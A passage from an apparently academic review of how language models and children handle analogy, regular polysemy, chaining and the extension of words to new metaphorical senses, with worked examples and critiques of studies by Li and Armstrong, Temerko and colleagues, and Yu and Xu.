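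*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the general idea of the *counterfactual task*, which keeps a procedure but changes an assumption, as in doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. Models usually did better than chance on these tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions, so they relied partly on a general procedure and partly on familiarity with the usual case. Letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet are counterfactual tasks. Word meanings are harder to shuffle, because a text in which "cow" means "lamp" mainly tests whether the model can ignore the usual meaning of "cow".

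The available test designs rule out different explanations for a correct answer. Reordering the options reveals a preference for the first answer, but a model that has memorized "cow:calf" will choose "calf" in any position. A distractor close to "cow", such as "milk", reveals reliance on association but does not rule out recall. Writing new questions about familiar words prevents recall of a published list, but the pair itself may occur in thousands of ordinary sentences. The function-vector and linear-decoding experiments also cannot rule out recall of familiar pairs, because the researchers kept only facts that the model already got right.

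Only new words or new senses ensure that a model cannot answer an analogy by recalling the word pair from training. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used invented animals, such as the BOF, to do this for people in 1973. A similar test for a language model could use a short text that introduces an animal called a "morp" and its young, called a "blick", followed by the question cow:calf::morp:?. If the text contains no other new word, the model can pick "blick" just because it appears near "morp". The text therefore also needs invented words for what the morp eats and where it sleeps, and these must appear as often as "blick" and as near to "morp". The model can then answer only by using the relation between cow and calf.

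## Do models represent the sense patterns that words share?

A four-term analogy can also be made from only two words. In "chicken the animal is to chicken the meat as salmon the animal is to salmon the meat", the relation holds between two senses of one word. Static embeddings give both senses the same vector, so researchers have either looked for signs that this vector mixes two kinds of meaning or used a model such as BERT to make a separate vector for each sense.

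### Words that mix two classes

Boleda, Padó and Utt (2012), in *Regular polysemy: A distributional model*, took the first route. They used 39 broad classes of meaning, such as ANIMAL and FOOD, and gave each class a vector by averaging the count-based vectors of words that belong to that class alone ("cattle" and "robin" for ANIMAL). The vector for a pattern is the average of its two class vectors, and a word fits the pattern to the extent that it lies close to this average:

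score(word, ANIMAL–FOOD) = cos(word, ½ (ANIMAL + FOOD))

Suppose the first coordinate counts neighbours typical of animals and the second counts neighbours typical of food. If ANIMAL is (10, 2) and FOOD is (2, 10), the pattern is their average, (6, 6). "Carp", at (5, 4), has a cosine of 0.99 with the pattern, while "leopard", at (9, 1), has a cosine of 0.78.

The formula contains no step from animal to food. Unlike an offset, an average doesn't depend on order, so FOOD–ANIMAL would get the same vector as ANIMAL–FOOD. Boleda and colleagues describe the method as based on attribute similarity, Turney's term for feature similarity.

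They tested it on 60 patterns. For each one, the program ranked 40 words, ten with both senses of the pattern, ten with only the first, ten with only the second and ten with neither. For ANIMAL–FOOD, it had to rank "carp", "eel" and "hare" above "leopard", "pork" and "scissors", so it could not succeed just by finding animals. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is calculated by finding the share of words ranked so far that are correct at each correct word, then averaging these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.31.

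The best version averaged 0.399 and beat both a random ranking and a ranking by word frequency on 44 of the 60 patterns. Scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. ANIMAL–FOOD, the textbook example, reached only 0.361. Some apparent mistakes came from the dictionary data in WordNet, which lists "almond" as a plant but not as a food, so the test counted "almond" as a wrong answer.

The gain over chance is small, and the transfer it shows is modest. The test words were new to the program in that none had contributed to the class vectors, but the corpus already contained uses of carp and hare as food. The program could therefore detect that a word was used in both senses, which is easier than predicting that a word with only one sense could take on the other.

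### Sense analogies in BERT

Li and Armstrong (2023), in *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy in a Contextual Word Embedding*, took the second route. They collected sentences in which people had marked the sense of a word, for five patterns:

| Pattern | Example of each sense | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and meat | "The chicken flew" / "the delicious chicken" | 26 |
| Container and content | "The red box" / "I hated the whole box" | 12 |
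| Location and organisation | "England is far" / "England instituted reforms" | 10 |
| Artifact and information | "The book fell" / "the suspenseful book" | 10 |
| Process and result | "The building took months to finish" / "the building is sturdy" | 13 |

Part of the material came from film and television subtitles, which three research assistants labelled. They could not agree on a single sense in 30% of cases, mostly because lines such as "Go get the chicken" fit both the animal and the meat. Li and Armstrong dropped those lines. They then ran each remaining sentence through BERT, averaged the word's vectors from the last four layers, and averaged again over all sentences with the same sense. This gave one vector for chicken the animal and another for chicken the meat.

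A typical question gave the program the meat sense of chicken and both senses of salmon, and the answer was the animal sense of chicken. Li and Armstrong used LRCos, which combines a classifier with cosine similarity. The classifier learned to tell animal senses from meat senses using all the words of the pattern except chicken and salmon, and the cosine measured closeness to the meat sense of chicken.

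Li and Armstrong compared each pattern with three controls. The first used homonyms, such as "bat". The second used polysemous words picked at random, so that they shared no pattern. They drew both of these samples 5,000 times and averaged the results. The third used a classifier trained on a different pattern. For example, it learned to separate locations from organisations and was then tested on separating animals from meat. Animals took the place of locations because linguists regard each as the base sense of its pattern.

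Accuracy was higher for all five patterns than for the homonyms and the random polysemous words. It also differed between the patterns, though it was too close to separate animal/meat from container/content, or process/result from artifact/information. Li and Armstrong take this as evidence that regularity comes in degrees, which agrees with the dictionary counts of Lombard and colleagues.

In the third control, classifiers borrowed from other patterns did worse than a pattern's own classifier in four cases out of five, but surprisingly, they always did better than the homonyms and the random words. When the researchers swapped the base and extended senses before borrowing a classifier, accuracy fell for all but one pattern. Several patterns therefore seem to share something in the step from base to extended sense. Li and Armstrong speculate that this step is a move from concrete to abstract.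 That fits books and countries, but not chicken, since the meat is no more abstract than the animal. For artifact/information, the borrowed classifiers did as well as the pattern's own, so the success there may not depend on anything specific to books.

The shared word form may explain part of the apparent transfer from salmon to chicken. To get from France to Paris, a program must choose among many capitals. The chicken case is easier because both senses share a word form, and BERT's vectors for one word tend to lie near each other. The cosine can therefore find the right word, and the classifier only has to decide which sense is the animal. Homonyms had the same advantage and still did worse, so the word form does not explain the whole result. The difference arises because BERT places the animal uses of different words in one region and the meat uses in another, while the two meanings of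 "bat" have no counterpart in other homonyms.

Li and Armstrong also compared the directions of the steps from one sense to the other and found the same overall pattern, though a few differences were no longer significant. This comparison looks like better evidence of a shared relation, but the 2023 analyses lack a control like Fournier and colleagues' shuffling test. The steps may therefore share only the general direction from animals to meats.

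Li and Armstrong also tested whether closeness of meaning could explain why some patterns did better. They correlated each pattern's accuracy with the average cosine between its two classes and found r = −0.34 (p = .58), so if anything the patterns with closer senses did slightly worse. With only five patterns, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant, so the test could have detected only a very strong relationship. They rightly call the result equivocal. *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy via Sense Analogy Questions* (Li and Armstrong, 2024), the extended version of the paper, again found no evidence that overlap in meaning explains the effects. It also reports that the classifier and the cosine both contributed to accuracy, and that a variant of the method raised accuracy by 10%.

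All five patterns are metonymic, and both senses of every word were in ordinary use. The researchers removed words that were missing from BERT's vocabulary, such as "yak", "prawn" and "quail". The classifier was not trained on "chicken", but BERT's training text mentioned chickens many times, both as animals and as food. These experiments therefore show that the model organises established senses by pattern, but they did not test how it handles a sense that nobody has used.

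### New metaphorical senses

Temerko and colleagues tested unused senses, and metaphorical ones. They took 190 English sentences, with 115 target words, from the acceptability experiment of Lombard and colleagues. The sentences were of three kinds:

- *New senses* that follow an existing pattern, as in "We can see the knee of the chair getting damaged". Legs, arms and backs already moved from bodies to furniture, but knees did not.
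- *Nonsensical senses* that follow no pattern, as in "My brother painted the curry of the controller in blue".
- *Established senses*, as in "My dog chewed the tongue of my new shoes".

People had rated each sentence from 0 (no sense at all) to 100 (completely acceptable). To get a comparable number from a language model, Temerko and colleagues used *surprisal*, which measures how improbable a word is in its context:

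surprisal(word) = −log p(word | context)

A word with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has 9.2. If a model treats new senses as people do, surprisal at the target word should be lower in sentences that people find more acceptable, so the correlation should be negative.

The correlation between surprisal at the target word and the ratings was −0.78 for RoBERTa-large, the best model, and −0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. Multilingual BERT-type models had weaker correlations, as weak as −0.47. Both RoBERTa-large and Llama separated all three kinds of sentence, so they gave "knee" in the chair sentence more probability than they gave words in the nonsensical ones. On the 42 metaphorical sentences available in French, no model's surprisal correlated significantly with the ratings, possibly because the sample was small.

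A high correlation over all 190 sentences does not say much about patterns, because a model could earn a good part of it by telling familiar uses from odd ones. The comparison with degrees of regularity is more specific. People rated new senses differently depending on whether the pattern had low, medium or high regularity. The models separated low from medium and low from high, but not medium from high. The table adds correlations with two measures of regularity and with the frequency of the target word:

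| | Share of base-sense words that have the extended sense | Number of words with both senses | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human acceptability | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa-large surprisal | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B surprisal | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.27 |

The signs differ because high acceptability should go with low surprisal. For people and for both models, the proportion of words that make the shift matters more than the number that do. This is the most interesting finding, since there is no obvious reason why a model that only memorized individual uses would follow the proportion. However, it rests on seven patterns with five words each.

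Temerko and colleagues also tested closeness, the similarity between the target word's vector and the average vector of its sentence. The results depended on the model, the layer and the way of calculating similarity. In the fourth layer of RoBERTa-base, the correlation with acceptability was −0.31 with ordinary cosines and +0.56 after rescaling the vectors. They found no clear trend across models and therefore prefer surprisal. Llama was more consistent than the other models. From its ninth to its seventeenth layer, all three ways of measuring similarity gave correlations between 0.40 and 0.58, so closeness correlates with acceptability in at least one model.

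The Llama surprisal figure has a separate problem, because Llama predicts each word only from the words before it. Its probability for "knee" depends only on "We can see the", and would be the same if the sentence went on to mention a patient instead of a chair. The figure can reflect the new sense when the context comes first, as in "Some zoos are trying to protect the doctor from extinction". RoBERTa predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, as people in the original experiment could, and Temerko and colleagues suggest that this is why it agreed better with the participants. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for left-to-right models, which is to show the model the sentence with a blank in place of the word, then measure the word's surprisal in a second, complete copy. In that paper's data, this raised the correlation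 with ratings of metaphor novelty by a few points.

### Is surprisal just word frequency?

Rare words are improbable in almost any context, and a metaphor that uses a rare word may seem more novel to readers. Surprisal could therefore correlate with human judgements of novelty without measuring anything about senses. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested this on 15,155 metaphorical words that crowdworkers had rated for novelty, taken from a corpus of fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. They used Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes whose developers saved copies throughout training.

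Word frequency predicted metaphor novelty better than surprisal did in every setting. A word's rarity in general English correlated with its novelty rating at 0.66. The surprisal of the smallest Pythia model reached 0.45 at the end of training, and larger models did worse. Surprisal did best after only 128 training steps, when its correlation with novelty was 0.62. At that point it also correlated at 0.95 with the rarity of words in the training text. So the model's surprisal matched people's novelty ratings best when the model had learned little more than which words are common.

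This is a serious warning, but it weakens the result of Temerko and colleagues less than one might expect. Frequency can only produce a false agreement if it is related to both sides, and in their data it had almost no relation to the human ratings (0.04). One can estimate the correlation between surprisal s and acceptability a with frequency f held constant:

r(s, a | f) = [r(s, a) − r(s, f) · r(a, f)] / √[(1 − r(s, f)²)(1 − r(a, f)²)]

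For RoBERTa-large this gives (−0.78 + 0.21 × 0.04) / 0.98 = −0.79, almost the same as before. For Llama it gives −0.66 instead of −0.65. These estimates are rough because they mix two kinds of correlation coefficient and assume linear relationships. Temerko and colleagues looked at each factor separately and left a joint regression for later work.

The two studies probably disagree because their sentences come from different sources. Metaphorical words in a corpus range from very common to very rare, whereas researchers who construct sentences can control word frequency. One of the sets that Momen and colleagues used has 104 words, each with a conventional and a novel metaphor, so word frequencies are identical in the two groups. Surprisal was still related to novelty in this set. The relationship also grew stronger with model size on such constructed sets, but weaker on corpus text. Temerko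 and colleagues, who also used constructed sentences, found that the larger version of a BERT-type model nearly always did better than the smaller one.

The difference in surprisal between the two sentences could also come from feature similarity between the new word and the words that usually fill the slot, which is harder to dismiss. Models often read about the leg, arm or back of a chair. "Knee" is close in meaning to all three, so a model that has learned to expect them will also give "knee" some probability in the same place, even if it does not represent a pattern that extends words for body parts to parts of objects. "Curry" is not close in meaning to any part of a controller. Controlling for frequency does not rule out this explanation. That would require testing new senses that follow a pattern but come from words unlike its established members.

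### Children extend patterns to invented words

Psychologists have used invented words, which have no established links to other words, to test whether young children expect the sense patterns of their language. In *Daxing with a Dax*, Al-Mughairy, Foushee and colleagues (2015) studied the pattern in which one word names both a tool and the action done with it, as "shovel" does. They relied on children's tendency to assume that a thing has only one name.

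Twenty children aged four and five met Monkey, a character who speaks his own language. In one video, Monkey shovelled sand into a bowl while a voice said that he was "bucking" it. The voice did not name the shovel or the sand. The experimenter then asked for "the gork" and showed pictures of a shovel and of sand. If children expect "buck" to name the shovel as well as the shovelling, they should take "gork" to mean the sand. The children chose the sand, or its equivalent in other videos, 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

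Association with the scene does not explain this, because the sand was as much a part of the scene as the shovel. A second experiment used unfamiliar tools and substances, in case the children had merely translated "bucking" into "shovelling" and remembered that English uses the same word for the tool. The children again expected the word for an action to name its tool. When the voice used the new word for the substance instead, they picked the tool as the meaning of the second word. A third experiment suggested that three-year-olds may not yet have this expectation.

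Srinivasan, Berner and Rabagliati summarise similar findings for other patterns in *Children's use of polysemy to structure new word meanings*. Four- and five-year-olds who learn that "tima" means a chicken readily accept it as a word for the meat. Children find unrelated meanings much harder. When a story used "rope" for what was clearly a spade, even seven- and eight-year-olds often pointed to the rope, though they understood an invented word in the same sentence.

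Their own experiments also tested what children think the new sense covers. Children usually extend the name of a solid object to other objects of the same shape. Some children and adults heard a material called "some gup" and an object made of it called "a gup", while others heard two different words. Those who heard "gup" for both were more likely to extend the object's name to things made of the same material, as English speakers do with a "tin". The effect disappeared when the two meanings had no visible connection. Participants thus used the older sense to infer what the new one covered, which goes beyond recognising that a word belongs to a pattern.

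These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the experiments on models, because no child could have heard "buck", "tima" or "gup" in either sense. But the comparison is uneven in other ways. The children saw the tool being used and could draw on what they knew about tools, whereas a model has only sentences. They also chose between two pictures, and the senses were closely associated, unlike a knee and a chair.

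The experiments also do not show how much the children relied on their knowledge of English and how much on their understanding of tools and actions. Srinivasan and Rabagliati (2015), in *How concepts and conventions structure the lexicon*, found almost all the English patterns they examined in 14 other languages, which suggests that the patterns follow from how people think about the things concerned. But the specific senses varied between languages, so speakers must also learn which words their language extends. A child who expects a "dax" to be the tool for daxing will be right about "hammer" and "shovel" but wrong about "broom", which English speakers do not normally use as a verb, though some children do ("Don't broom my mess").

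## Extending a word to a new sense: closeness against analogy

A child who takes "dax" to be the tool for daxing follows a pattern that many English words share. *Chaining*, a theory of how words gain senses that the linguist George Lakoff popularised in 1987, does not depend on a shared pattern. It holds that speakers express a new idea with a word that already has a sense close to it. Later senses can attach to the new one, so a word may end up with senses that have little in common. For example, board games, ball games and the Olympic Games share no single feature, but each resembles some of the others.

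Chaining extends a word to a new sense whose features are similar to those of an existing sense. If this is right, "chicken" and "salmon" both name meat because an animal is similar to its own meat, and neither extension is modeled on the other. This is plausible for "chicken" but less so for "arrive at a conclusion", since a conclusion is not much like a place. Lei Yu and Yang Xu, of the University of Toronto, built several computer models of chaining, and Yu then designed a test that directly compares closeness and analogy as explanations.

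### Testing chaining against history

Ramiro, Malt and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings*, compared five versions of the theory on 6,318 of the most frequent English words. Their data came from the Historical Thesaurus of English, which dates word senses over more than a thousand years and arranges them in a hierarchy. They measured the closeness of two senses by their places in this hierarchy:

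s = 2p / (l₁ + l₂)

Here l₁ and l₂ are the depths of the two senses, and p is the number of levels they share. Researchers call this measure *Wu–Palmer similarity*. One sense of "game", a celebratory event, is five levels deep, and another, an ancient sporting contest, is six. They share two levels (the social world, then leisure), so s = 4/11, or 0.36.

Each model started from a word's oldest sense and predicted which of the other senses came next. The models differed only in where they looked for closeness:

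| Model | The next sense is the one closest to |
|---|---|
| Exemplar | all existing senses, on average |
| Prototype | the most typical existing sense |
| Progenitor | the oldest sense |
| Local | the most recent sense |
| Nearest neighbour | any one existing sense |

All five models predicted the historical order better than chance, and the nearest-neighbour model did best. Ramiro and colleagues suggest that this way of adding senses takes speakers the least effort. In a simulation with 15 random points, the links between neighbours totalled 2.9 in length, compared with 9.9 when every new sense attached to the oldest.

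At each step, the candidates were only the senses that the word later acquired. The test therefore shows that close senses tend to come before distant ones, but not that closeness decides which senses a word acquires. It could not explain why English speakers use "hammer" as a verb but not "broom".

*Predicting emergent linguistic compositions through time* (Yu and Xu, 2021) uses a large collection of English books from 1850 to 2000 to test how well models predict, decade by decade, which verbs will take which nouns. The task includes wrong answers. For example, people drove horses and carts before they drove cars, so a model given the older uses should predict "drive" for "car" and not "fly".

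They compared a prototype model, which averages the nouns a verb already takes and measures the distance to that average, with an exemplar model, which measures the distance to each noun separately. One of their cases is "supercomputer". Suppose it lies at 0 on a line, with three things people store data or goods in at 1 (a computer), 9 (a fridge) and 9 (a box), and three things people wear all at −5. The average of the storage nouns is 6.3 away and the average of the clothes is 5 away, so the prototype model predicts "wear a supercomputer". The exemplar model averages e^(−distance) over the nouns, which gives 0.123 for storing and 0.007 for wearing. It favors storing because the computer is very close, even though the fridge and the box are far away.

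The best exemplar model scored 0.878 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best prototype model scored 0.815. Both combined word vectors with pictures and with facts from ConceptNet. With word vectors alone, the exemplar model scored only 0.686. The ConceptNet facts mattered most, and removing them made the model worse at predicting some figurative phrases, such as "kill the process". The range of new senses a closeness model can predict therefore depends on how it measures closeness, and it can predict some metaphors if its vectors record what things do as well as what they are like.

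In later work, Yu and Xu (2025), in *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, showed that the two models are the ends of one scale. Their model sorts the nouns a word already takes into K clusters with centres μ₁ to μ_K, and minimises

Σₖ Σₙ |n − μₖ|² + λK

The inner sum runs over the nouns n in cluster k, and λ is the penalty for each extra cluster. If λ is 0, every noun gets its own cluster, which is the exemplar model. If λ is large, all the nouns share one cluster, which is the prototype model. On English verbs, an intermediate λ came within 0.01 of the exemplar model's accuracy while storing less than a thirtieth as many points. A nearest-neighbour model, which did best in the thesaurus test, did much worse than either, so the evidence on which form of chaining is right is mixed.

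Yu and Xu acknowledge that models of this kind often fail on metaphors, such as extending "arrive" from arriving at school to arriving at a conclusion. Better clustering of the known uses cannot help when the new use is far from all of them.

### Hiding a sense from a language model

In *Word Sense Extension*, Yu and Xu (2023) kept a language model from relying on memorized uses such as "arrive at a conclusion". They took 1.47 million Wikipedia sentences containing 7,599 words with more than one sense, which a program had labelled by sense. For each word, they chose one sense at random as the target. They replaced the word with an invented token wherever it had that sense, and with a different invented token everywhere else. They then trained a network with BERT's architecture from scratch on the altered text. The network learned each token's meaning from the sentences containing it, and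 had no information that the two tokens had once been the same word.

In the test, the program sees a sentence with a target token, such as the one that stands for "arrive" in "arrive at a conclusion". It has to choose, from 100 tokens, the one that could be extended to express this meaning. Only the other half of the same word counts as correct, so chance gives 1%. Let h be the contextual embedding of the target token in its sentence, and let h₁ to hₙ be the embeddings of a candidate in its own sentences. The models score the candidate as follows:

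prototype: exp(h · h̄), where h̄ is the average of h₁ to hₙ

exemplar: (1/n) Σᵢ exp(h · hᵢ)

Both formulas measure closeness between the new sense and the old ones. Yu and Xu also trained the network to do the task better, using the tokens from 70% of the words. In each step, the program matched 16 target tokens with their other halves by reducing

−log [ score(right candidate) / Σ score(all candidates) ]

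They tested it on the remaining 30% of the words, so every test word was new to this stage of training.

| Method | Correct without this training | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two tokens in the new sentence | 14.0% | 25.6% |
| Probability that the candidate fills the gap | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Prototype | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Exemplar | 29.2% | 37.8% |

The gain from training carried over to new words, which Yu and Xu see as a sign that words share regularities in how they extend. That is possible, but the training could also have given the network a better general measure of closeness without teaching it any patterns of extension. The scores without training are high partly because WordNet, the source of the sense labels, divides meanings very finely. Many target senses are almost the same as a sense the word kept, so matching them requires little extension.

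Accuracy generally fell the further the target sense was from the word's other senses in WordNet's hierarchy. In examples with more distant senses, the trained exemplar model ranked the right token second out of 100 for a prisoner's "cell", fourth for a reporter who "covers" breaking news, and 43rd for a sentence about Madonna not having "grasped" the concept of her mother dying.

The model's first choices for "grasped" were the tokens for "understand", "resolve", "know", "get" and "convey". "Understand" is a good paraphrase, but the scoring counts it as a mistake, so a low score does not always mean a bad answer. The choices still show the limit of closeness, because the model, given the idea of understanding, picked words that already mean something like it, while a speaker who coins a metaphor picks a word whose existing senses are about something else.

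The training helped with a more ordinary task, deciding which sense a word has in a sentence. A system with one of the stronger existing designs correctly labelled 67.8% of senses that were absent from its labelled training data, and 71.5% after practice on word sense extension. It could then tell, for instance, that someone who feels like "shrinking out of sight" is drawing back in fear, not getting smaller, although its labelled data contained that sense only once. This version kept every word whole and started from the ordinary BERT, which had read such uses, so the improvement is in recognising rare senses, not in extending words to new ones.

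### Patterns in place of single senses

The failure on "grasp" suggests using other words that make the same step. If "get" also extends from objects to ideas, its two uses could help the model place the new sense of "grasp". Yu rebuilt the task around such shared steps, using the same 39 classes, or meta-senses, as Boleda and colleagues, taken from the CoreLex inventory. Each meta-sense has one anchor entry in WordNet, and a noun sense belongs to the class whose anchor is nearest in WordNet's hierarchy. A verb or adjective takes the class of the noun it applies to, so "arrive at" has the meta-sense DEFINITE QUANTITY when air arrives at an altitude, and "cold" has PSYCHOLOGICAL FEATURE in "a cold attitude". Yu's labels for the two uses of "grasp", ITEM and INFORMATION, are only illustrative, since CoreLex has neither. Its nearest equivalents are probably ARTIFACT and COMMUNICATION.

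Yu calls a pair of meta-senses an alternation if some word has senses in both, and a systematic alternation if at least 50 words do, each with more than ten example sentences for each meta-sense. This gave 50 systematic alternations. They range from ANIMAL–FOOD, as in "chicken", to SUBSTANCE–TIME, as in wasting food and wasting time. They also include close pairs such as ACT–EVENT and PROCESS–STATE, where a word's meaning hardly changes from one to the other.

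The final data contain about 880,000 sentences and 7,346 words: 3,155 nouns, 2,576 verbs and 1,615 adjectives. Yu kept only the two most frequent meta-senses of each word, so each word belongs to one alternation, and then took the 100 words with the most examples from each alternation. That would give at most 5,000 words, and Yu does not explain the larger total.

Within each alternation, Yu divided the words into training words and test words. Training words kept their normal form, so "grasp" could appear with both objects and ideas. Yu replaced every test word with two invented tokens, one for each sense. In Yu's illustration, "arrive at" becomes "galumph" when someone arrives at a school and "chortle" when someone arrives at a conclusion. Yu then trained the model, again a BERT-style network with random starting weights, to fill in hidden words in all the sentences.

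To test whether the model can extend "galumph" to conclusions, the program takes a sentence u with "chortle" in it. It puts each of 100 candidate tokens in place of "chortle", calculates each candidate's contextual embedding h(t, u), and picks the candidate t that minimises

|h(t, u) − h(chortle, u)|²

The answer is correct only if the program picks "galumph". The scoring in the earlier task compared the new sense with the candidates' vectors in their old sentences, but this one puts each candidate into the new sentence.

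### Two training objectives

Before the test, Yu trained some of the models further on the training words, with one of two objectives. The *analogical* objective treats the step between meta-senses as an offset, as the parallelogram rule does for pairs of words. Let h(w, m) be the average contextual embedding of word w in meta-sense m. The offset for w between the meta-senses m and m′ is

z(w) = h(w, m) − h(w, m′)

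and for two training words w₁ and w₂ from the same alternation, the objective is to minimise

Σ |z(w₁) − z(w₂)|²

The *associative* objective expresses chaining. It takes a word w with the related meta-senses m and m⁺, and another word v whose meta-sense m⁻ does not form a systematic alternation with m. It then minimises

Σ ( |h(w, m) − h(w, m⁺)|² − |h(w, m) − h(v, m⁻)|² )

This pulls the two senses of w together and pushes the unrelated sense of v away.

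As printed, both objectives have a minus sign in front of the sum, which contradicts Yu's description. Minimising a negative squared distance would push the offsets apart without limit, so training would never converge. The minus sign is therefore most likely a misprint.

A small example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose "grasp" lies at (1, 2) for items and at (5, 3) for information, so the step from items to information is (4, 1). Another training word, "get", lies at (2, 1) for items. The table compares two possible places for its information sense:

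| "Get" with information | Step from items | Analogical objective | Distance term of the associative objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| (6, 2) | (4, 1) | 0 | 17 |

The associative objective favours (3, 1), which is close to the old sense. The analogical objective favours (6, 2), which is far from the old sense but matches "grasp". The test word "steal" lies at (2, 0) for items, and applying the shared step to it gives (6, 1). A chaining model would not reach that point from anything near (2, 0).

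The program does not add an offset during the test, however. It still picks the nearest contextual vector, so offsets matter only through how training has arranged the space. They could help because a contextual embedding depends on the sentence. If, after training, replacing an item with information moves any such verb by about (4, 1), then inserting the item token for "steal" into a sentence about information should move it from (2, 0) to about (6, 1), where the information token for "steal" should already be. Yu did not examine whether this is how the improvement arises.

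The analogical objective is also zero when every word's two senses coincide, because all the offsets are then equal. This is the extreme case of what the associative objective favors, and nothing in the formula rules it out. The results suggest that training did not end in this solution, since the two kinds of model behaved quite differently.

### What Yu found

Yu varied the share of training words in each alternation from 0 to 80% and trained five independent models at each level. All the models did better as the share rose, and the analogical ones did better than the associative ones.

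Even when no word in the training text appeared on both sides of an alternation, the models did much better than the 1% expected from guessing. Yu concludes that the network had captured some relatedness between the two domains while learning to fill gaps. Shared context could also explain the result. The two halves of "steal" have much of their context in common besides the object, such as thieves, victims and the word "from", and this alone could bring their vectors together even if the network had learned no pattern.

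Similarly, for all the scores, the fact that verbs for items also apply to information narrows down the kind of token to look for, but doesn't settle whether to choose "steal" or "get". That choice depends on capturing what stealing a car and stealing a secret have in common. Like LRCos, the method therefore needs both a shared pattern and a match between the particular words.

The rise in scores with more training words is harder to interpret than the gap between the models. Yu drew the 99 wrong candidates from the other test words of the same alternation. With 80% of 100 words in training, only 20 test words remain, and they provide 40 tokens, so some candidates must have come from elsewhere or appeared more than once. This could have made the task easier, but it should not affect the comparison between the analogical and associative models at the same training share. Yu also tried using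 the tokens most similar to the target as wrong candidates, and the scores did not change significantly.

To measure the influence of closeness, Yu correlated accuracy with the Wu–Palmer similarity between the two meta-senses of each alternation. This similarity was calculated in WordNet, so it doesn't depend on the model's own vectors. All the models did better on alternations between similar meta-senses, but the strength of the correlation varied. With 20% of the words in training, it was 0.80 for the associative model and 0.42 for the analogical one. With 80%, it was 0.70 and 0.48. For the model with no training words, it was 0.52.

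The model therefore still depended on closeness after analogical training. Its correlation was only a little below that of the model with no training in extension, and much of the contrast comes from associative training having made the dependence stronger. The correlations are also less certain than they look. Yu gives p-values below 10⁻³⁵, which 50 alternations cannot produce even with a correlation of 0.80, so the calculation must have used many more data points than alternations. With the 50 alternations as the sample, the 95% confidence intervals for 0.70 and 0.48 overlap, at roughly 0.52 to 0.82 and 0.23 to 0.67.

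The alternations with the largest gains from analogical over associative training are all between unlike things:

| Alternation | Example | Wu–Palmer similarity | Associative | Analogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTIFACT–ATTRIBUTE | light box, light colour | 0.276 | 8.7% | 36.1% |
| SUBSTANCE–TIME | waste food, waste time | 0.158 | 11.0% | 35.7% |
| LOCATION–CONSEQUENCE | reach a destination, reach a goal | 0.213 | 13.3% | 36.8% |

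These are the three best cases out of 50, so they overstate the typical gain, but they match the prediction that separates the two theories. Chaining predicts that a word stays near its old senses, and it does worst where a metaphor takes the word furthest from them. Yu trained the analogical model for 24 passes through the data and the associative one for 8, but extra training alone would not explain why the gains were largest on the distant alternations. Yu then tested whether the same training helps models understand metaphors and idioms in running text.

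### How new the new senses were

Training included both halves of every test word. A model that has to extend "galumph" to conclusions has already learned what "chortle" means from many sentences that use it with conclusions, so only the connection between the two tokens is new. This is closer to finding the right word for a known idea than to understanding "steal information" on first hearing, when the listener has to work out the new sense.

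Most of the answers were also wrong. Even in the three best cases, the analogical model missed more than 60% of the time, and its accuracy averaged over all alternations was at most about a third. How bad this is depends on how well people would do, which Yu did not test. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable paraphrases, as "understand" was for "grasp".

Yu's models also do not account for the direction of an extension. English speakers extend "chicken" from the animal to its meat, but they do not extend "beef" from the meat to the animal. The analogical objective cannot represent this difference, because reversing both offsets leaves the distance between them unchanged. Yu's test scores are averages over both directions, so they do not measure it either. Ideally, the test would give the model a word's older sense and have it predict the newer one, but Yu could not find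 reliable dates for enough senses.

*ChainNet* (2024) later supplied part of what was missing. It covers all 22,178 noun senses that WordNet lists for 6,500 English words, and labels each as basic or as derived from another sense by metaphor or metonymy. It also identifies the source of each derived sense. Researchers could use these labels to test the direction of an extension and to compare metaphor with metonymy directly, whereas Yu used distance in WordNet as a stand-in. The resource has only nouns, so it would not help with "grasp", "reach" or "steal". Yu's comparison also still needs independent replication. Yu and Xu cited that comparison in 2025 as a limit on their own chaining models, and left combining chaining with analogy to future work.

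## Metaphor and idiom: where closeness misleads

"My lawyer is a shark" means that the lawyer is vicious and does not let go. The words closest in meaning to "shark" do not reflect these qualities. Kintsch (2000), in *Metaphor comprehension*, found those words with latent semantic analysis, which counts words in 37,000 documents and compresses the table as Turney did for word pairs. The cosine with "shark" was 0.74 for both "fins" and "dolphin", 0.70 for "diver" and 0.69 for "fish". It was −0.01 for "lawyer", so the two nouns also looked unconnected.

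The example comes from the psychologist Sam Glucksberg, who listed nine features of sharks. Four apply to the lawyer (vicious, predatory, aggressive, tenacious) and five do not (fast swimmer, fish, sharp teeth, leathery skin, gills). The five that do not apply had an average cosine of 0.28 with "shark", and the four that do apply only 0.06, so closeness to "shark" ranks the features in roughly the wrong order. Closeness to "lawyer" ranks them correctly, but by a small margin, with 0.08 for the features that apply and 0.01 for the others.

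### Comparison or category?

Traditional accounts, going back at least to Aristotle, hold that a metaphor draws attention to properties that two things share. *The Career of Metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) illustrates this with "dew is a veil". Dew and veils both cover things, but they are also both silent, and nobody takes the sentence to mean that dew is silent. And if dew shares a property with a veil, the veil shares it with dew, yet "a veil is dew" makes no sense.

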